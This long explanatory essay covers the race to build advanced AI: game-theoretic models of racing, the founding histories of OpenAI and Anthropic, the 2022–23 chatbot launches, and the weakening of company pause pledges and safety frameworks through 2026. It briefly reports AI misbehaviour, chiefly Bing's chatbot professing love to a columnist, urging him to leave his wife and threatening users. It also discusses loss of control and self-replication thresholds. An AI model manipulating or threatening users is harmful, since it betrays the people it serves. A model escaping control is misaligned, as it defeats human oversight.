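*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, models the race as a game in which two countries each choose either to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and neglect risk. The first country to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for war, misuse or loss of control.

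Leaving aside *c*, accelerating against a patient rival is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25, so that the gain is 20. One country's payoffs are then:

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
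|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It keeps to the normal pace alone | 30 | 10 |

When the cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When the cost is 30, a country does best by matching its rival, so it should be patient if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be patient. In general the threshold is the gain divided by *c*, so the worse the catastrophe, the less trust the countries need to be patient.

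Fear of catastrophe has no effect on a country that is certain its rival will accelerate, because it will bear *c* either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when they compare their options, so making it worse deters nobody. In RAND's model, however, *c* counts in full while the rival is still patient, because the country would be causing a catastrophe that might otherwise not happen. A penalty that falls only on the country that accelerates doesn't cancel. In the example, a penalty above 20 makes patience the best choice whatever the rival does.

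Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose between patience and acceleration in every round until AGI arrives, and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. A country that accelerates in one round can expect its rival to accelerate from then on. If both countries earn more by being patient than by racing, and AGI is probably many rounds away, that threat can keep them patient even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. As AGI gets closer, future profits count for less and the prize counts for more, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain at the stage where it matters most.

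Despite its title, the report doesn't establish which game the United States and China are playing, because it does not estimate *A*, *B*, *x* or *c*. It also assumes that both countries agree on their values. If one government thinks *c* is large and the other thinks it is small, the first may want an agreement that the second would break. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, presents a bleaker one-off game between the two countries, in which cooperation would bring the highest growth but each does best by sabotaging the other.

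### The trust dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to build superintelligence first, called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman reply that the usual case for an American race depends on assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating, and they derive three dangers from them.

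The most immediate danger is war. A government that expects a rival's project to end its ability to defend itself has a strong reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide the project, but data centres on that scale are hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close and there would be no lead to use for safety work. Better security would stop spies from stealing the research and erasing the lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

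Loss of control is also more likely under these assumptions. The case for racing depends on very fast improvement, because if AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. But very fast improvement would leave the least time to develop methods of control. And a system that could defeat the world's armies would threaten its own country if it escaped control.

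The last danger is to democracy. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A fast, secret project would leave little time to build checks on that power.

If racing is this dangerous, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's printed table has these last two numbers swapped, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did.) With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, and even unreliable inspections could provide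 that much confidence.

Many arms-control efforts have failed over inspections, because a check thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect fewer problems with inspecting superintelligence projects, because these would need enormous data centres that are visible from outside, and no country's economy depends on superintelligence yet. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

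The argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions, but others can reject it. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a large but not decisive advantage has less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack, and may again face RAND's prisoner's dilemma. The danger to democracy may also not deter the decision-makers, since some of them could end up with the power.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the advantage would be so complete. They also point out that racing makes the other side more likely to race. Models in which both sides choose once and simultaneously leave out this effect, though governments can see at least some of what their rivals are building.

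### Objections to the models

Much safety work also makes a better product. Customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions or deletes their files, so a company that prevents these faults may gain an advantage over its competitors. Askell and colleagues accept that precautions can help a company move faster. Their argument requires only that some precautions help less than other uses of the same money. On this reading, the safety level in the 2013 model covers only the precautions that don't pay for themselves. This answers, in principle, the objection that safety work can help a company compete, but the race is much less worrying if the remaining precautions are few or matter little. None of these models includes an estimate of their number or importance. The objection applies less to Gan's model, because it holds safety spending fixed and the danger comes from reaching each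 level of capability before researchers have had time to learn how to make it safe.

Liability, regulation and reputation help to keep drug companies careful, and they also change the payoffs in a race. In RAND's terms, they are costs to the party that accelerates, so they discourage racing even when a rival is certain to race. Askell and colleagues expect them to be weaker for AI. Regulators and even developers struggle to measure how safe a system is, and a company can move to a country with looser rules. If a single system put its owner a decade ahead, the owner could profit from it without having to please customers. The objection is therefore strongest for ordinary, visible harms, and weak for a catastrophe that no company could pay for or for rivalry between states that are not subject to a common court.

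The race may also never end. Askell and colleagues describe one in which companies try to stay ahead instead of reaching a final goal. In RAND's model, if coming second is worth 90 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating falls from 20 to 2.5. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead firms to release AI too early in order to be first, or to wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. Rushing is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

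In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms still race when risk is low, even though nobody ever wins outright. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can be stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI.

The hardest objection to answer is that the models assume the trade-off they study. The 2013 model subtracts safety from speed by definition. In the Chicago model, speed and safety draw on the same budget. RAND assumes in its model that accelerating causes the shared cost, but acknowledges that haste might instead cause small accidents, a public backlash and a slower race. The models' results are therefore not evidence that real laboratories face the trade-off.

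The 2013 model predicts that a leading laboratory takes more precautions as its lead grows. Comparing the behavior of laboratories with and without a close rival would test this. If laboratories mostly recover what they spend on safety, their precautions should depend little on how close the nearest rival is.

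## 2015 to 2024: how laboratories founded on safety came to compete on products

OpenAI's founders believed they were in a race before they had built anything. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that came out through Musk's later lawsuit. Altman's reasoning was much the same as Vinge's in 1993, except that the rival he expected to keep going was Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

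When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding that December, it described a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman and other backers, and did not mention Google or DeepMind. In private, the founders were worried about DeepMind. On launch day, after hearing that it was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole staff, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped". OpenAI was competing for researchers years before it had anything to sell. The emails are better evidence of motive than the announcement, because the founders did not write them for the public.

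Openness was partly a way to recruit. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told the other founders in January 2016 that sharing everything was right for the time being, but that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch statement, which aimed to spread AI as widely "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible".

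### The charter and the cost of computing

OpenAI said in its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, that it was concerned the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

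In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger disappears if the runner-up is certain to stand aside and the leader believes it will. In its charter, OpenAI left the details of standing aside to case-by-case agreements and would judge for itself which projects were safety-conscious enough to stand aside for. It also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believed policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so its plan was to compete until AGI development reached a late stage.

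Competing soon became expensive. According to emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever thought in early 2016 that large computing clusters mattered less than good ideas, but he had changed his mind by June 2017. Engineers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, and he estimated that the minimum cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. A month later he proposed increasing OpenAI's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000. He guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Fortune (2024) reported from the company's figures that OpenAI, as a non-profit, raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, which together is a little over 1% of $10 billion.

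Musk and the other founders agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but fell out over who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI chose which of the founders' emails to publish while Musk was suing it, though both sides wrote them long before the lawsuit. Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The figures make that plausible for a laboratory that meant to match Google, but they don't show that it had to match Google. Sutskever's 2017 plan called for having the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

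In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the control of the non-profit's board. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it was concentrating on new AI technologies, "not commercial products". That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that a product would be the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus".

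OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, says that without the cap, shareholders might have reason to pursue unlimited gains and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The cap shrinks the prize for winning, which helps in every model of a race. But someone who invested $10 million would reach the limit only at $1 billion, and until then would have as much reason as any other investor to want faster growth.

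Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2025, according to The Decoder. That October, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, still under the non-profit's control, and Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's share at 27%. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the following spring, omits OpenAI's earlier promise to stop competing. Altman instead expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

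### Anthropic's second attempt

A group of senior OpenAI staff led by Dario Amodei, who had run its research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the group wanted to pursue its own vision with people it trusted, and that the common account of the departure as a protest against OpenAI's Microsoft deal was false. The founders chose a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, and raised money from private investors from the start. They needed frontier models to study, so they needed the same chips and engineers as OpenAI.

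Anthropic's first important product decision was to delay a release. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it wrote that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and held it back to avoid speeding up AI progress. It said it was releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic gave up an advantage by waiting, because OpenAI became the company that introduced the public to chatbots of this kind, but it waited only until rivals had caught up.

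In a pitch to investors that became public the next month, Anthropic argued that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A fundraising pitch is weak evidence of what the founders believed, but it shows that they were using this argument to raise money two years after leaving OpenAI.

### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *The New York Times* reported the following February that a stronger model, GPT-4, had been almost ready, but some executives worried that a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot first. Staff put ChatGPT together from an older model in about two weeks.

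The non-profit's board was not part of the decision. Former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release made without any communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but another director, Tasha McCauley, gave the same account in her testimony, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

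Google had built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and kept it from the public. In mid-December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, had told staff that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would damage its reputation. A week later *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper, citing an internal presentation, reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a "green lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews of AI products.

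Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft opened a test version of a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", speaking of Google. On February 8, journalists noticed that an advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Some of that loss probably reflected investors' fear of competition from Microsoft rather than the mistake.

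Bing's failures were stranger. In a two-hour conversation with the columnist Kevin Roose, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It also threatened other users. On February 17 Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges after finding that long ones confused the model. A user in India had already complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 about a rude test chatbot called "Sidney". Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, later testified that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch, she thought the model posed no great risk but that OpenAI needed reliable habits before more powerful models arrived.

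Google let the public use Bard on March 21. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested it had called it "a pathological liar", that one had begged the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority. That month *The New York Times* quoted an internal email in which the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace had written that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. He thought that the first company to start would win in the long run, and that the difference was sometimes "measured in weeks".

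### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had looked for dangerous behaviour. By OpenAI's measurements, the released model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content. In the system card, the document describing the model's risks, OpenAI said it had delayed the release partly because it worried that a race would lower safety standards. Forecasters it consulted suggested that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would calm such a race, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

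On the day of the release, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4 all along. The cautious release and the careless one therefore used the same underlying model, five weeks apart, but the companies making the decisions were in different positions. OpenAI already had the most popular chatbot in the world and no rival had shown anything better, so it gave up little by testing for longer. Microsoft was a distant second in web search and had much to gain from surprising Google. In the formal models, too, the competitor that gambles is usually the one that is behind. But Microsoft may also have been less careful because it had less experience with such models, and one pair of launches isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

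### The letter asking for a pause

A week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter about what it called an "out-of-control race". The institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Musk.

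The players in a stag hunt need a verifiable pause that covers everyone, but nobody had a way to verify one in 2023. The letter also gave no way to tell whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the proposal a terrible idea. He saw no realistic way to carry it out without governments, and he did not want them halting technologies they didn't understand. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers whose work the letter cited objected that it focused on imagined future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power.

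Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which was close to what the letter asked for. But OpenAI had the best model available and was building products on it, so we can infer little from this about its willingness to fall behind competitors. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. No frontier laboratory announced that it was pausing because of the letter, though several later wrote frameworks describing when they would pause.

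TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'* reports that Musk cited the letter in his lawsuit as a sign of his concern about safety. But according to OpenAI's timeline, he started his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed it. His actions are consistent with wanting time to catch up, but also with preferring a pause and expecting none, like the firms in the Chicago model that race towards something they think is dangerous.

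### The board removes Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He was back within five days. The directors' sworn testimony in 2026 points to a broad loss of trust, although many observers had guessed that the board acted to stop something dangerous. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who voted to remove him, said there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever had prepared a 52-page document for the board alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy.

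Safety became an issue because the directors could not check what they were told. One of their worries was the use of GPT-4 in India. Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her that the legal department had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when lawyers asked whether he had been telling the truth. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's change of structure, not about which of these witnesses was right.

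How the board lost is better documented than why it acted. Employees were about to sell shares in a planned offer, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever also signed, and later said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Nadella testified that Microsoft discussed 14 possible new directors and vetoed at least two of them, although he described its input as suggestions.

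The board still had the legal control that OpenAI designed in 2019 to put its mission ahead of profit, but it could not use that control against staff whom an investor was ready to hire. A board that tried to delay an important model might meet the same resistance, but this has not been tested because the board never ordered a delay.

During those days the remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, Reuters reported from Sutskever's testimony. Merging with a safety-minded rival is close to what OpenAI said in 2019 it was willing to do to avoid a race. But nothing in the testimony suggests the directors were invoking the charter, and the talks did not lead to a merger.

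### The people who left in 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike described from the inside the same trade-off as the Chicago model. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line The Verge quoted that July, and added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

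Not every departure should be counted as a protest. Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic in August to work on alignment (keeping AI working toward human goals), said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. His stated reason is more credible than most because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares.

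Campbell left OpenAI after it disbanded her team, which had been preparing for the risks of AGI. She told the court that the company had come to focus less on research and more on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Under cross-examination, she said that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

Someone could make the same complaints about a company with no rivals. But Steven Adler, another safety researcher who left late in 2024, blamed competition. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that the faster laboratories raced, the less likely anyone was to solve alignment in time.

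### What rivalry explains

Google's case is the closest to a clean comparison of how one developer behaves with and without a close rival. Google had a working chatbot and a review process, and one of its executives had explained on record why it should wait. It sped up the review process within weeks of a rival's launch. Anthropic also held Claude back until other developers had come closer to matching it.

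OpenAI spent seven months on GPT-4, when it was well ahead of its competitors. In May 2024, with Google and Anthropic close behind, it released GPT-4o after compressing the main safety tests into about a week, *The Washington Post* reported. One employee told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. GPT-4o was also a smaller step beyond existing models than GPT-4 had been, so it needed less testing.

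These cases make it likely that competition weakened precautions over when chatbots were released and how they were reviewed. They are weaker evidence about precautions against catastrophe, because in 2022 Google mostly feared embarrassment, and perhaps also the loss of search advertising. Companies faced market pressure to avoid that kind of harm, as the reaction of Google's shareholders and Microsoft's hurried limits on Bing showed. We also can't tell from the record how reluctant the executives were, because skipping a review out of fear of a rival leaves much the same evidence as skipping it for money. Either motive could have produced Schillace's email.

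The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that nobody can hold back alone. Anthropic kept Claude from the public for about a year and lost the chance to be first, but it still became one of the leading laboratories.

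## 2023 to August 2026: what competition did to voluntary safety commitments

After the open letter of March 2023, the leading laboratories began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set conditions under which they would stop development. In each, a company names a dangerous ability that a future model might have, chooses tests for it, and promises to have safeguards in place before it trains or releases such a model. The companies have since revised their frameworks, and comparing the versions shows which promises they withdrew as competition grew.

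### How a safety framework works

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy covered only catastrophes directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2 because the model gave would-be attackers little reliable help beyond what a search engine offered. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

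For its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic promised that before training a model, it would make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before release, leading experts would spend dozens of hours on each danger trying to get seriously harmful help from the model, and Anthropic would release it only if they failed. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

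A model gains abilities while it trains, so Anthropic needed a margin for error. It would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which the model became dangerous. If the warning point is 1 and the danger point is 6, a model at 0.99 triggers no warning, but Anthropic would test it again just below 4 and could stop there with some margin left. This works only if the tests detect the right abilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that they were not comprehensive.

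OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these needs safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. For self-improvement, High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test for Critical is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and said it would halt development until it had.

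Governments then asked for the same thing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The governments set no penalty for breaking these promises. By early 2026, 12 companies had frameworks. But Z.ai, a Chinese company that had signed in Seoul under the name Zhipu, still had none that summer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework.

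### The clauses about rivals

A promise to pause hurts a company most when a rival is close behind, and the companies have rewritten their promises to allow for this.

In 2023 Anthropic said that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would not treat a catastrophic risk from its own model as acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too. It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe, but said it would still consult governments in that case.

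Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, while the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

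OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another company releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first confirm the facts, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

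The clause is defensible because if people can already get help with a chemical weapon from one company's model, another company prevents little by refusing the same requests. But suppose three companies follow this rule, with safeguards worth 8, 7 and 6 on some scale, and a fourth releases a comparable model with safeguards worth 2. The clause then lets all three drop to just above 2, so the least careful company sets the standard for the rest, much as in Polborn's model. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company decides for itself whether it has met that condition, and each cut may look harmless on its own.

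Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's general promise to pause. The policy separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its level 3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as security strong enough to resist theft by foreign states. Anthropic described the problem as one of collective action: if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful one would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. It also said that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

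The new policy still provides for delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it needs to contain the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

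Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown. It is acting like a player in a stag hunt, who waits only if the others will probably wait too. The rule about leads also matches Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a leader takes more care as its lead grows, which an externality alone would not explain. The policy is therefore good evidence that competition limits what Anthropic will promise, although it does not show how Anthropic would behave with a large lead.

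### Why Anthropic gave up the promise, and who objected

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

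Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it thinks the industry's models pose a high risk but goes ahead because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain this, and its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

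Some of what Anthropic gave up was unrelated to pausing. It had promised that once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for models that double the pace of progress. The company would therefore reach a more advanced stage of recursive self-improvement before the policy required anything extra.

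Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund agree that the company let people believe the promise was binding and failed to correct them. They worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return. They also point out that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign hard for regulation, and that Anthropic did less than its own argument called for.

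Even so, they came to prefer the revision to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception in the footnote. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be open about what it would do, partly because they had never expected it to pause. If they were right, the original promise had never offered much protection, so the revision removed less than it appeared to.

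### Less time to test

Competition can also weaken a framework whose wording stays the same, because faster releases leave less time for testing. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers now goes through automated tests, while human experts do slower checks when an internal safety group asks for them. The Decoder noted that this revision followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Anthropic had already moved its regular tests from every three months to every six, because frequent testing was taking time from other work.

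Neither change proves carelessness, since an automated test can replace weeks of manual work and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less scrutiny. But some evidence takes a long time to collect. Anthropic supported a trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory biology, and found that more powerful models are available before such studies end. The faster capabilities improve, the more often a company has to decide on a release before it has the results.

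Companies have also released models without first publishing safety reports. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its safety report, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. Google called the early release experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When a model comes out without a safety report, outsiders cannot yet check the company's tests, though the company may have run them.

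### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, has graded AI companies since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts in AI and its governance judged nine companies on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts used public documents, news reports and a survey, with evidence up to June 3. The table compares the overall July scores with the December scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where 4 is an A and 1 is a D. It also gives the July grades in two of the six categories.

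| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
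| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's policy allows the company to proceed when it considers the industry's overall risk high, but the company has not said it intends to release a model it knows to be unsafe.

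The three leaders' scores barely moved. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but that was enough to lower its letter grade. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same period that it dropped its promise to pause. The reviewers criticised that decision but also gave credit for other measures, such as outside audits, so an overall grade can hide the loss of one important promise.

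The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share its concerns. Companies that publish more also give reviewers more material to credit. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and received four of the five lowest scores. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because customers can add whatever controls they need to those models themselves.

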